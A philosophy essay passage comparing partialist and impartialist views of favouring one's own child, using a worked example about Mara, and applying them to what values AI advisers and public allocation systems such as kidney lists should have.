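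To compare these views, imagine that Mara has a free hour. She can help her own child with reading, which has an 80% chance of producing 10 units of benefit, for an expected benefit of 8. Or she can tutor a child she has never met, who would gain 12 units if the lesson worked. Assume that the choice has no other effects, for instance on her bond with her own child. The table shows whom she should help in three situations:

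| Situation | Expected benefit to the other child | Jackson | Hooker | Moderate partialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara knows little about the other child, so the lesson has a 40% chance of working | 4.8 | Own child | Own child | Own child |
| A teacher briefs her, so the chance rises to 80% | 9.6 | Other child | Own child | Own child |
| The other child instead needs an urgent lift to hospital, worth 500 units, with an 80% chance of success | 400 | Other child | Other child | Other child |

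Jackson's argument stops supporting Mara's favouritism once she knows enough about the other child. It could also imply that a busy father should leave his son and help a pupil he knows better. Michael Smith describes a similar case in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009). A man called Bloggs has $100 to give to his child or to a stranger, and believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that nothing else would differ. Bloggs gives the money to his child. Better prediction can't justify his choice, because he already knows what will happen.

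Hooker would support Bloggs, since he thinks we should favour our children even when a stranger would gain somewhat more. He also thinks there is a large grey area before the stranger's gain becomes big enough to change the answer. He and a partialist would disagree only in a different kind of society. Suppose people discovered a way of raising children communally that preserved everything valuable in family life, could be introduced without burdening anyone and left everyone better off. The best rules might then require Mara to spend her hour with whichever child would gain more. A partialist would say she still had a special reason to help her own.

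Smith thinks the objection about our nearest and dearest is really about what happens when many people try to do the most good. They would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone might end up worse off. Parfit made the opposite point, that everyone might end up worse off if all parents favour their own children. Hooker's theory is one response to Smith's problem, because it assesses rules by their results when most people accept them.

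Another worry about the middle view is that people who accept impartial foundations will start applying them to everyday decisions. Hooker replies that hardly anyone shows too much concern for strangers, because natural affection for those close to them is so strong. This reassurance applies less to AI systems, which have no children of their own. A system might also know as much about millions of strangers as it does about Mara's family, which would weaken Jackson's reason for favouring her family. A developer who wants an assistant to respect Mara's favouritism would therefore have to train it to follow the rules for parents rather than apply the underlying impartial principle directly.

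Hooker also thinks that if two theories fit our judgments about rules equally well, we should prefer the one that justifies those rules impartially. A partialist like Jeske, who thinks some reasons need no further justification, has little reason to accept this tie-breaker.

### What is a learned value system for?

Whether a system should lose Mara's partiality depends partly on its job. If it only has to predict what she will do, removing her partiality would make it less accurate. Making her preferences coherent would too, because any consistent ranking mispredicts at least one of the choices in her cycle.

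Advice is different because an adviser can help Mara think again. If she asks how to do some good with her hour, it might tell her about the tutoring scheme. But the advice would also influence the preferences it was meant to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates people's preferences, and that satisfying them doesn't show whether a system respected people or shaped what they wanted. If an adviser slowly persuaded Mara that her child was nothing special, she would come to agree with its advice, but her agreement wouldn't show that she had been wrong before.

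The case for impartiality is strongest for systems that distribute public resources. Hooker quotes Cottingham's examples of a judge who decides a case in favour of her cousin and an admissions officer who reserves a place for a friend's daughter. Both are giving away things that don't belong to them. A partialist can condemn both and still let Mara spend her own hour as she likes. Hooker thinks officials must still avoid wrongs such as fraud and robbery, even when committing them would produce the most benefit.

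Two systems in the same hospital might therefore need different values. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* notes that clinicians favour their own patients, for example by ordering helpful tests without worrying much about the cost. An assistant working for a doctor could reasonably favour that doctor's patients too, but a system that decides who gets the next kidney could not, because it is accountable to every patient on the list.

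In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues develop this idea into a general proposal. They criticise "preferentism", which treats human values as preferences, rationality as satisfying them as fully as possible, and alignment as matching the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this as the dominant technical approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects.

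On their account, preferences are evidence about values, not the target. They point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not reporting what they want for themselves. Similarly, Mara could want the kidney for her own child and still judge that a good allocation system would ignore her wishes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a good assistant. It doesn't assume a preference from one context applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her values and lets them change without manipulating her, and it may refuse to harm others on her behalf. By these standards, an assistant could help Mara plan an afternoon with her child, but not help her forge a prescription for a drug that another patient needs.

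The distinction Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw between kinds of preference also matters for public systems. They say that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare. Mara's wish for her child to be treated first concerns someone else's welfare, and adding up such wishes puts orphans at a disadvantage. A hospital that counted only welfare preferences, and weighted them equally, would give an orphan the same standing as Mara's child. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want a single AI system to maximise everyone's combined preferences, however impartial it is. They think no developer has the incentive to build one, and that it would concentrate too much power.

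A defender of preference-based alignment could reply that people have preferences about roles too. Mara wants her assistant to be devoted to her and the kidney list to be impartial, and a system that understood all her preferences would know this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this in their example of copyright holders who can veto the copying of their work. They say we could see the veto simply as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. The defender could add that a system needs a deep understanding of what people want in order to follow the spirit of a norm, so relying on norms doesn't make its task much easier. Expected utility theory also has well-developed mathematics, while the theory of negotiated norms for AI is still at an early stage.

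Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that some preferences deserve no weight. If 70% of a town wants its own ethnic group to get kidneys first, a system that adds up preferences might give that group priority, while a norm of equal treatment would forbid it. But the same 70% might dominate the negotiation over norms. The researchers therefore want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and the minority could surely reject a rule that puts the majority first.

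Someone must also decide who counts as affected. The economist Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" when it covers only the members of a fixed group, and "open" when it also takes outsiders' viewpoints seriously. A kidney list could treat every citizen alike and still exclude foreigners. If only citizens negotiated its rules, none of them would have much reason to object to that exclusion.
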